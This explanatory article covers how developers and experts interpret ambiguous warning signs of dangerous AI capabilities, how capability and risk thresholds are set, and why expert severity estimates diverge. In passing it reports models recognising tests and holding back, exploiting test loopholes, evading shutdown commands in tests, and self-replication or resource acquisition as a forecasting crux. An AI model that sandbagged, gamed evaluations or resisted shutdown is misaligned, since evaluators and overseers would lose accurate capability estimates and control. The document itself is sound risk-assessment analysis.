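# How experts judge ambiguous warning signs of dangerous AI capabilities, and how thresholds are set

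## What warning signs, severity and thresholds are

Companies that build the most capable AI models test each new one for skills that could help someone do great harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. The results are often unclear and experts interpret them differently, but the developer still has to decide whether the model needs stronger protection before release. Since 2023, several companies have published rules that set in advance which findings should force that decision, and governments have begun to require such rules by law.

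Google DeepMind faced a decision of this kind in November 2025 over a new model, Gemini 3 Pro. The company's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes two groups of hacking exercises. Each exercise in the older group tests one difficult step of an attack, such as writing a program that exploits a known flaw. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest, up from 6 for the earlier Gemini 2.5 models. Each exercise in the newer group simulates a whole attack, in which the model has to scout the target, exploit a flaw, map the network and then exploit another flaw. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of those 13 from start to finish. Its results on the older group put it past an "alert threshold", which the company sets a little early to get warning of danger. But because the model completed none of the whole attacks, the company concluded that it was still below the more serious level,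 at which a model helps attackers enough to cause severe additional harm. The company judged the model fit for release and kept protections in place as a precaution.

A score like 11 out of 12 is a *warning sign*, a test result, behaviour or incident that is evidence, but not proof, that an AI system is dangerous or soon will be. The exercises are *capability evaluations*, which test what a model can do in a dangerous field, usually on tasks that stand in for the real one. *Safeguards* are measures that reduce risk from a model. A developer can train it to refuse harmful requests, monitor how people use it, restrict who has access, and guard its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Someone who stole the weights could run the model with the other safeguards removed.

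### Three questions inside a severity judgement

*Severity* means how bad the situation behind a warning sign is, combining the probability of harm with its size. Many risk specialists use "severity" for the size alone and call the combination "risk", as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung do in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). Under the broader definition, an expert who rates a warning sign as severe has judged whether the model has the capability, how likely harm is if it does, and how large the harm would be, often without separating the three questions.

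A formula helps to keep them apart. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the expected harm from one type of attack as

expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success.

The harm a model adds is the expected damage from attacks with the model available, minus the expected damage without it. Expected damage is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each succeeds and the damage each success causes. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model raises the chance of success from 2% to 4%, and each success causes $10 million in damage. If attackers make ten attempts a year, the model adds $2 million of expected damage a year; if they make a thousand, it adds $200 million. No test measures the number of attempts, so two experts who agree on every test score and on the damage per successful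 attack could still differ a hundredfold in their estimates of the added harm.

Capability evaluations mostly help estimate the chance of success. They do this by assessing *uplift*, which is how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the same person without it. Uplift depends on the person as well as the model. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro might save technically trained users time on chemical and biological tasks, but that it gave less trained users minimal help and sometimes set them back. Uplift also depends on the baseline. Google DeepMind compares with a world that has no generative AI, while OpenAI's biological threshold compares with the tools available in 2021, according to the wordings that the research organisation METR collected in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

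The number of attempts depends on how many people want to do harm, how able they are, and whether they can get access to the model. The harm per success depends partly on how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability *could* lead to large-scale harm and gave little thought to how likely it was. They regard this as a mistake that can make thresholds too strict, since malicious people may lack access to the model, or defences may improve. But nobody has good figures for these factors. Google DeepMind calls its own estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse highly uncertain because it lacks historical data, and it does not attempt a quantitative estimate for AI systems that automate AI research.

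### Why test results are ambiguous

Tests usually leave even the question about capability open, partly because the test task stands in for one that nobody can safely or lawfully run. Google DeepMind asks its models multiple-choice questions about biology and chemistry because an attacker would need such knowledge. But an attacker would also need, among other things, laboratory skills learned through practice. A low score is therefore mildly reassuring, but a high score is only weak evidence that a model could enable an attack. Similar gaps exist outside biology. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points to consistent differences between what AI agents appear able to do on benchmarks and the real tasks they perform reliably.

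A low score can also mislead, because it records only what the testers managed to get out of the model. Better instructions, software tools, more computing time per answer or more tries might raise it. Google DeepMind gave its models between 10 and 200 attempts at each hacking exercise and counted the exercise as solved if any attempt succeeded. Evaluators call this effort to bring out a model's best performance *capability elicitation*. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that tests can show when a model reaches a threshold as long as the testers have done enough elicitation. How much is enough depends on who else will try to draw out the same skill. According to the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), outsiders may work much harder at drawing out a dangerous skill than its own testers do, so its tests have to err on the side of caution.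 The company makes an exception for skill at AI research, because it expects no outside group to try much harder than it does.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, reports that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and more often exploit loopholes in the tests. A model that recognises a test may hold back, so that evaluators miss a dangerous skill, while one that finds a loophole may score above its real ability. Gemini 3 Pro exploited loopholes in two of the 11 exercises it solved. Google DeepMind's specialists read the transcripts and counted both exercises as solved, because they judged that the shortcuts had made them only slightly easier and that the model could probably have solved them properly.

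Failure on a test is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a skill, so several developers apply safeguards unless they can *rule out* the capability, that is, show with enough confidence that the model lacks it. When Google DeepMind cannot do so, it labels the model "cannot rule out" and protects it as if it had reached the capability level. It did this with an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, in the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear domain, and later concluded from further analysis that the model had been below the level. The rule guards against missing a real danger, but it also restricts some models that turn out to be harmless. Under this rule, poor tests can trigger safeguards as readily as a capable model can.

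Human judgement has to fill the gaps that tests leave, and there are established methods for collecting it. *Expert elicitation* is a structured way to get numerical estimates from experts, along with how uncertain they are. Google DeepMind used a small version of it to interpret its hacking scores. For each of more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years, one or two specialists estimated what each phase had cost the attackers. The company then estimated how much of each phase AI could foreseeably take over. A *Delphi study* is an expert elicitation run in rounds, where experts see each other's anonymous answers and reasons and may revise their own. A *superforecaster* is a generalist with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in forecasting tournaments.

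### Kinds of threshold

A threshold specifies what result will trigger action, and it is set before the result is known. Koessler and colleagues favor this order because a company that already has a finished model has strong incentives to find the risk acceptable. Thresholds can be based on different measures, and those closer to the harm itself are harder to measure.

The easiest quantity to measure is the computing power used in training. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. This *training-compute threshold* works because models trained with more computing have tended to be more capable. But the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, notes in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that better algorithms now produce capable models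 with less computing, so the threshold can miss small dangerous models and include large harmless ones. The Forum and Koessler and colleagues both recommend using training-compute thresholds only as a first filter.

A *capability threshold* is a level of capability, fixed in advance, at which a developer must have stronger safeguards. For example, the Emirati company G42 watches for a model that could enable someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon. Most company frameworks use capability thresholds. Capabilities are easier to test than risk is to estimate, but these thresholds don't account for who will use the model or what defences they will face.

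A *risk threshold* states the limit as a probability and size of harm. Other industries have long used them. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest limiting how many percentage points a system may add to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. They consider risk thresholds the more principled kind because they concern the harm that society cares about and let cyberattacks and biological weapons be measured on the same scale. But they also think that current risk estimates are too unreliable to base release decisions on, and that a company facing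 a risk limit has a reason to produce low estimates. They therefore propose deciding the acceptable risk first, using it to work out where the capability thresholds should go, and then relying mainly on the capability thresholds.

A *red line* marks a capability or behaviour that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. For example, a red line could ban any system able to copy itself onto outside computers without human permission, however closely its developer watches it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) cites the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an international campaign for clear and verifiable limits of this sort on universally unacceptable risks. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records that Anthropic at one time used "red line" for capabilities too risky to release *under its existing safeguards*. Those are capability thresholds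 as defined above.

Companies also differ on whether a capability threshold includes the required safeguards. Under Anthropic's definition, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes, reaching a threshold signals both a meaningful rise in risk under the existing safeguards and a need to move to a higher standard of protection. Google DeepMind defines its "critical capability levels" by the danger alone, as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation. It recommends a security standard for each level but may wait until a model reaches that level to choose specific measures. Crossing a threshold can therefore mean that a particular set of protections is now required, or only that the company has to work out which protections would be enough.

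Differences in wording can matter just as much between two companies' thresholds for the same danger. Anterola and colleagues find that OpenAI's cyber thresholds depend on what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much expected harm the model adds. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's "High" level and remain below Google DeepMind's threshold.

### From company policies to law

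In 2023, METR introduced the idea of a published safety policy built on thresholds. Anthropic published the first such policy that September, and OpenAI followed before the end of the year. Google DeepMind's first version dates from 17 May 2024, four days before the British government published the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In these commitments, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. According to the UK Government's announcement, they also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The wording let each company define its thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model. At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to work on shared thresholds, according to the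 UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists capability thresholds in nine of them and conditions for halting development in eight. Bengio and colleagues found that explicit numerical limits on risk, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, remained uncommon. The policies also change often. Google DeepMind had reached the fourth version of its policy by April 2026, when it added a lower tier of capability levels for harm that is significant but not severe.

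So far, laws have mostly required companies to have thresholds but let them choose where to set them. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, published in 2025, calls for signatories to define measurable risk tiers based on model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines by the number of casualties and the dollar value of damage.

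## Why experts share a concern and disagree about its severity

Two experts can look at the same test result, both become more worried, and still give estimates of severity that differ by a factor of hundreds. The following example is invented, but it uses the standard arithmetic for combining a belief with new evidence.

A new model passes a hard test. Expert A and Expert B each ask whether the model is dangerous, in the sense that it would let an attacker do serious harm that used to be out of reach. Each has a *prior*, the probability they gave to this before seeing the result. Each also gives the result a *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable a pass is if the model is dangerous than if it is harmless. Bayes' rule combines the two:

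odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio,

where the odds are the probability that the model is dangerous divided by the probability that it is not.

Expert A started at 2%, or odds of 2 to 98. A thinks a dangerous model is ten times as likely to pass as a harmless one, so the odds become 20 to 98, a probability of 17%. Expert B started at 20%, or odds of 20 to 80. B suspects that a fair number of harmless models could pass too, so B treats a dangerous model as only five times as likely to pass. That makes the odds 100 to 80, or 56%. Both would say yes if asked only whether the result is worrying.

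Now suppose that A expects 100 deaths if the model is dangerous, while B expects 10,000. A's expected harm is about 17 deaths and B's about 5,600, so their estimates of severity differ by a factor of roughly 330. Most of this gap comes from the death tolls, which differ by a factor of 100, while the probabilities differ by a factor of 3.3. The test has no bearing on the death tolls, so even if A and B agreed on how likely the model is to be dangerous, their estimates of severity would still differ by a factor of 100.

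Agreeing about the evidence can even widen the gap between their percentages. If B also uses a ratio of 10, B ends at 71% instead of 56%. The two experts were 18 percentage points apart before the test and are 54 points apart after it.

| Likelihood ratio both experts give the result | Expert A | Expert B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the result is uninformative) | 2% | 20% | 18 points |
| 10 | 17% | 71% | 54 points |
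| 100 | 67% | 96% | 29 points |
| 1,000 | 95% | 99.6% | 4 points |

Both experts multiply their odds by the same likelihood ratio, so B's odds stay about 12 times A's. But a ratio of ten raises A's estimate from 2% to about 17% and B's from 20% to about 71%, which widens the gap between them from 18 percentage points to about 54. The gap narrows to 18 points again only at a ratio of about 196, and a test that is just a proxy for the real task will rarely provide evidence that strong.

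### Where the disagreement comes from

A and B could disagree about their priors, their reading of the evidence, their threat model, or the size of the harm. A *threat model* is an account of who would use an AI system to do harm, by what steps and against what defences. In the example, the word "dangerous" and both death tolls depend on a threat model, and A may be picturing a lone criminal while B pictures a trained group that lacks one skill. A fifth source of disagreement is that people use words such as "severe" for different amounts of risk, so A and B could describe the risk differently even if they agree about the world.

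Experts can reasonably hold different priors about a kind of AI system that has never existed before, because there is no long record of past cases that would require them to start from the same probability. Robert Aumann proved that rational people who update by Bayes' rule cannot disagree if they start from identical priors and their conclusions are common knowledge. But *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, which considers whether this result could help groups whose members can each act alone, notes that the assumption of identical priors is problematic in practice.

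The likelihood ratio is hard to estimate for a similar reason. An expert has to know how often dangerous models pass the test and how often harmless ones do, but nobody has a set of models known to be dangerous to check against. B's lower ratio may reflect more experience with models that score well on tests and then do poorly at real tasks.

Threat models vary even among specialists in one narrow field. For *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) asked eight researchers to rank five scenarios by risk. Almost every scenario came first on at least one researcher's list and last on another's.

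A single probability can also hide what an expert means by it. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), illustrates this with a die on which one side certainly has a star and three others might. If asked how confident you are that a star will come up, you could reasonably say one in six, because only one star is certain. If asked whether a star could come up, you could reasonably say four in six. Two experts who know the same things about an AI system could therefore give very different numbers, depending on how each treats what nobody knows. CSET argues that the uncertainty in AI risk comes more from ignorance than from randomness, and points to methods that measure "belief" and "plausibility" separately.

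Some disputes are also partly about definitions and values. *Why They Disagree*, an INSEAD working paper on AI risk debates from the Lex Fridman podcast, breaks the opposing positions down into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. New test results can provide evidence about the factual premises and perhaps the causal ones, but they cannot settle how much weight to give a small chance of a very large loss.

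### An eight-week argument between forecasters

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out which of these sources mattered most in the dispute over whether AI could destroy humanity. It used an *adversarial collaboration*, a project in which people who disagree must show they can state each other's views fairly, then try to agree in advance on what evidence would change each side's mind. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the results.

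The project had 22 participants. Eleven were "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in an earlier tournament. The other eleven were "concerned" specialists, whom the organisers expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of these specialists. Over eight weeks, the participants argued on an online forum and met in pairs, one from each side, for video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

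The two groups' forecasts hardly converged. The median sceptic's forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' arguments had little to do with the concerned group's shift. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

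Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the disagreement. In a closing survey, each side listed the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other side had used. But as a reader pointed out in a reply to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the sceptics left out the first claim on the concerned group's own list, that humanity's survival would require many things to go right. The sceptics' own leading argument was nearly the opposite, that extinction would require many things to go wrong. The two sides treated different outcomes as the default, which in effect means they had different priors.

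Rosenberg and colleagues trace these starting points to broader views of how the world works. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction when they arrived, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. This group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics considered a poor guide to the future.

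The two sides agreed closely about capability. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They differed over what would follow. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the sceptics' median rose to 1% and the concerned group's to 32%. These forecasts were closer than those for existential catastrophe but still far apart, so the dispute was about more than whether a few people would survive. The groups' forecasts of harm came close only when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of very bad outcomes, including a large fall in human wellbeing. The sceptics' median was then 30% and the concerned group's was 40%.

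Many of the sceptics still considered themselves concerned. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one wrote. Another thought the policy response should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%, since both were far too high. People with very different estimates may therefore want the same precautions. Whether their disagreement changes the decision depends on where the threshold lies. This became a practical matter when Anthropic and OpenAI had to make decisions about the risk of biological weapons.

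### How far more testing could settle it

The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about the risk by 2100. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned 33 of them into questions for quick forecasts and developed a few of the most promising further. For each question, participants estimated how likely a "yes" was and how likely they would then consider a catastrophe.

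The question that would do most to bring the sides together was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar evaluator would find before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who distrusted theoretical arguments but said that real demonstrations of danger would persuade them. If there were no such finding, the concerned group would be reassured, because years of progress would have passed without these abilities appearing.

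But the expected effect was small. Rosenberg and colleagues paired every sceptic with every concerned participant and ranked the pairs by how much the answer would narrow their difference. The median pair started 22.7 percentage points apart and, on average over both possible answers, would still be 21.5 points apart after learning the result. The best question that 22 people found in two months would therefore be expected to close about 5% of that pair's gap.

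Part of the reason is that a consistent forecaster's estimate today has to equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% therefore can't also believe they have more than a one-in-ten chance of soon putting it above 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute adds that if one question could be expected to resolve most of a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

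The 5% is also an average over possible answers, and learning the actual answer can move people further. To illustrate how informative the better questions were, Rosenberg and colleagues use the example of a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and gives a crux a 20% chance of coming true. If the crux comes true, the sceptic's estimate rises to 3.4%; if not, it falls to 0.4%. At 3.4%, the sceptic would, like Expert A, be much more worried but still far from agreeing with the concerned group, whose estimates are typically around 20%.

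The two sides also wanted different evidence. The concerned group cared most about whether researchers would learn to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. The sceptics cared more about questions on lethal technologies and on AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Evidence that would answer one side's doubts would often not change the other side's view.

People would also interpret a positive result differently. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that, when asked whether an AI will resist being shut down, someone who already expects dangerous AI will picture a system defying a powerful government, while someone who doesn't will picture a harmless incident that only technically meets the question's wording. In the terms of the invented example, a person's prior affects their likelihood ratio. Precise test descriptions and published transcripts should reduce this problem,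 because they leave less for each side to imagine.

These results don't show that testing is futile. The study had few participants, and the organisers picked them because they disagreed. They made their forecasts just after GPT-4 appeared, and nobody asked them how they would respond if several cruxes came true together. Two independent results with a ratio of 10 each have a combined ratio of 100, which would bring Experts A and B much closer. But ten hacking exercises that all leave out the same hard part of a real attack are not independent, so passing all ten is much weaker evidence than multiplying their ratios would suggest.

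The participants were also arguing about the state of the world in 2100. A company deciding on safeguards asks a much narrower question, such as whether a particular model gives a novice real help with laboratory work. A controlled trial can answer that kind of question far more directly, and one has since been used to check forecasts of biological risk. More testing is likely to narrow disputes about what a model can do, but it will do less to narrow disputes about who would misuse it and how much damage would follow.

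Adversarial collaborations in other fields also rarely end with one side conceding. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects and found that the projects usually led to a deeper understanding of the problem but no clear winner. The sample included only people who had completed a project, so the results probably make the method look better than it is.

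### Concern among researchers who were not picked for disagreeing

A similar split appears among a broader group of AI specialists. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience or published work in machine learning. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Of the respondents, about two-thirds were academic researchers, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

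Of those surveyed, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements. A person can consistently believe that a danger deserves serious attention and that the people who warn about it most loudly exaggerate it.

The differences between professions follow the same pattern, with more disagreement about how serious the risks are than about whether to worry. On a five-point scale of agreement, safety researchers averaged 4.7 and industry staff 3.7 on whether researchers should be concerned. On whether the risks are overstated, they averaged 1.6 and 3.6, respectively.

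Field finds two clusters of belief behind these answers. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own and that humans can always switch them off. People who see it as an uncontrollable agent expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. Because their threat models differ, the two groups can interpret the same warning sign very differently. If a model evades a shutdown command in a test, the first group may see a bug that engineers will fix, while the second may see early evidence of the drive they predicted. But the groups are not sharply divided, since some of the linked beliefs have correlations as weak as 0.25.

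The least worried respondents knew the least about AI safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the hypothesis that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Field concludes that better communication should start with such concepts. The survey can't show that learning these concepts makes people more worried, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about them. The adversarial collaboration is also evidence against the idea that the disagreement comes simply from a lack of knowledge, because its sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and barely changed their views.

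Only about one in ten of the 1,090 people who received the survey answered it, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, so the percentages are a poor guide to the field as a whole. The finding that respondents shared a concern but disagreed about its severity depends less on who chose to reply.

### What 272 experts still disagreed about after three rounds

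Experts may disagree only because they understood a definition differently or overlooked a point that a colleague would have raised. A Delphi study is meant to remove this kind of disagreement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports one conducted with 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. It covered 24 kinds of AI risk, from loss of privacy to weapons development, and 214 of the experts completed all three rounds of rating and revision.

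To rate severity, each expert spread 100 points across five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. The experts rated the harm a risk would cause by 2030 if companies and governments took no additional measures against it. Someone who thought a risk would most likely do moderate damage but might kill millions could put 60 points on "substantial" and 10 on "catastrophic", which a single rating could not show.

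On average, the panel gave AI systems with dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm in that period, and false or misleading information a 12.8% chance. The two risks had almost the same mean severity scores, 3.49 and 3.44 out of 5. A reader who saw only those scores would miss that the panel thought dangerous capabilities were more likely to cause catastrophic harm.

The narrow 95% confidence interval around the 21.5% (16.9% to 26.4%) reflects uncertainty about the panel's average and gives little information about how much its members disagree. An average near 20% could come from a panel in which everyone answers 20%, or from one in which half answer close to zero and half answer 40%. Saeri and colleagues report that typical scores clustered around "substantial", while experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe. Experts also disagreed more about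 the severity of risks with no historical record, such as dangerous capabilities and AI systems pursuing unintended goals, than about familiar ones such as cybercrime.

The study had a strict definition of consensus, which required at least 90% of the ratings to fall within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60% to fall exactly on it. Saeri and colleagues applied this definition only to ratings of who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for addressing it. They did not apply it to severity because, they said, such a rule does not suit answers given as distributions. The study reports expert consensus that ordinary users are highly vulnerable to many risks, but this does not show whether the experts agreed on how severe those risks are.

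The experts disagreed about what to worry about most. Each chose three top concerns from the list of 24 risks. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of their lists, followed by power centralisation at 23.5%. If everyone had chosen at random, each risk would have appeared on about 12.5%. The experts' top concerns also did not always match the severity ratings. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth among the concerns but twentieth by severity. One possible reason is that experts rated severity only within their own specialities but could choose their concerns from the whole list.

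That division of labour probably affects the severity figures too, since people who specialise in a danger may be more alarmed by it than others are. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this and note that domain experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. They suggest that adversarial collaboration might resolve disagreements that the Delphi method could not. The 2023 attempt at such a collaboration gives little reason to expect it to resolve disagreements about severity, though it did show where the disagreement lay.

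### The same scale, used differently

Most severity ratings are a word or a number on a short scale, and the scale itself can add disagreement. The Delphi study used detailed descriptions to prevent this, but its levels still combined harms that are hard to compare. The catastrophic level included both a million deaths and authoritarian lock-in, a dictatorship that nobody can remove. Saeri and colleagues concede that lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. Two experts who each gave the catastrophic level 20 points could have had very different amounts of harm in mind. The scale also had a gap for financial losses, because "severe" stopped at $10 billion and "catastrophic" began at $100 billion.

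A study from psychiatry shows how far trained people can diverge on a shared scale. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 AI models' answers to invented messages about mental health problems. The psychiatrists scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including the severity and the likelihood of potential harm. They worked from written descriptions of every score and had practised together for 90 minutes beforehand.

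Their agreement was poor on all eight factors. The researchers measured it with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers. By convention, values below 0.40 count as poor, and the values for the eight factors ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. The correlation was 0.186 for severity of harm and 0.161 for likelihood of harm.

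Jafari and colleagues emphasise that disagreement was greatest on suicide and self-harm, where mistakes can be fatal. Their breakdown by type of risk broadly supports this. Scores for answers that might encourage suicidal thoughts differed from the raters' average by 0.598 points, compared with 0.461 for answers about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. But the difference was slightly larger, at 0.602, for answers that might reinforce hallucinations. All these differences are small on a five-point scale.

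Much of the disagreement was consistent. One factor was how clearly an answer stated the limits of what an AI can do. A psychiatrist and a colleague saw the same features in the answers but applied different standards. The psychiatrist gave high marks only if the answer explicitly said it came from an AI and not a professional, and scored 332 of the 360 answers at 2. The colleague was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Of the 170 answers the colleague scored at 4, the psychiatrist scored 163 at 2.

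The psychiatrists rated the severity and likelihood of harm on separate scales, but the two scores correlated at 0.914, which suggests that the psychiatrists formed one overall impression of risk and entered it twice. When experts assess a warning sign, asking separately about likelihood and severity may therefore not be enough to make them judge the two separately. Asking for numbers with units, such as deaths or dollars, should make it harder to reuse the same impression.

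The study had only three raters, so it can't show how common each standard is among psychiatrists, or whether a difference reflects a school of thought or one person's habits. The low correlations may also overstate the disagreement. If most of the answers were similar in quality, even modest differences between raters would outweigh the differences between answers. And judging a chatbot's reply to a distressed person is a different task from judging whether a model could help an attacker.

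Still, combining expert ratings into one figure creates a problem that Jafari and colleagues found. When one psychiatrist scored an answer at 4 and another at 2, the average of 3 matched neither psychiatrist's standard.

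## Expert forecasts of biological risk, and a laboratory trial that tested them

Experts who forecast the risk of a biological catastrophe disagree far more than the psychiatrists who gave scores of 2 and 4. The forecasters' probabilities can differ by factors of hundreds, so the method used to combine them can change the answer about tenfold. But in biology, researchers have also had a rare chance to check what experts believe. In 2025, they ran a large laboratory trial of whether AI helps beginners, and forecasters predicted the result before seeing it.

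### What experts expected if AI matched virologists

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* was the largest forecasting study of this risk when it came out in 2025. Its 68 participants were 46 experts in biology or biosecurity, most with doctorates, and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people, then estimated it again under 13 assumptions about what large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI system behind chatbots) could do by early 2026.

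The median expert put the risk of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year. The median rose to 1.5% if an LLM matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Those forecasts imply at least 300 and 1,500 expected deaths a year, respectively. Several of the other assumed capabilities raised the forecast by a similar amount, and the superforecasters' answers were close to the experts'.

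The Virology Capabilities Test has 279 questions, written and reviewed by virologists, about laboratory methods and why experiments go wrong. It leaves out explicitly hazardous material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which includes results for an AI model called Beam, describes the test as a measure of practical knowledge, not of the ability to carry out an entire biological attack. On the 107 questions that need no images, experts answered 21.1% correctly, so a model could double their score and still get most of the questions wrong. The forecasting study required the model to match the best team, which is harder than matching a typical expert.

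Most participants did not expect a model to match the best team of virologists until after 2030. But when the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio compared models with virologists, they found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025, only months after participants made their forecasts. The institute thinks models had probably also reached another of the 13 capabilities, giving strong answers to long questions about biological threats.

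Taken literally, this meant that the median expert now put the risk at 1.5% a year. Yet *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that when the institute later surveyed a different group of 77 people about nearly the same outcome, the median was again 0.3%. The difference may come from who took part, or from an assumption that companies would respond with safeguards. Or a test result may seem more alarming when people imagine it than when a model achieves it. That would be a problem for any company that sets a threshold by asking experts which future result would worry them.

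Another pair of answers suggests that the conditional forecasts are rough. The experts' median forecast was 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus, and 1.5% if a model got a high score on a troubleshooting test, even though the first assumption sounds far worse. Perhaps the experts thought that a model with such a high score would also help trained scientists, who are more likely to succeed. Or perhaps they gave roughly the same number for any dangerous model they were asked to imagine.

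The experts expected two safeguards together to remove almost nine-tenths of the added risk. Their forecast fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) and the law required makers of synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. An AI company controls only the first of these measures, so it can't claim the whole reduction for its own safeguards.

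All these numbers are medians. The Forecasting Research Institute published 95% confidence intervals around them, but like those in the Delphi study, these don't show how much the experts disagreed. They disagreed widely in the later survey, where a quarter of the respondents put the annual risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high, according to Parry and colleagues.

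### How the pooling method changes the answer

Suppose five experts forecast the annual risk of an epidemic at 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.5%, 2% and 20%. These numbers are invented, but the spread is realistic. Three common ways to combine them into one forecast are the median (the middle value), the mean (the sum divided by five) and the geometric mean (the fifth root of their product). Taking the geometric mean is the same as averaging the forecasts on a scale where each step multiplies by ten.

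| Method | The five forecasts | If the highest were 60%, not 20% | If the lowest were 0.001%, not 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Geometric mean | 0.9% | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| Mean | 4.6% | 12.6% | 4.6% |

Using the median assumes that the middle of the group is the best guide and that it doesn't matter how extreme the outer forecasts are. This protects the result against one careless or eccentric answer. But the fifth expert could also raise their forecast from 20% to 60%, perhaps because they know something the others don't, without changing the result.

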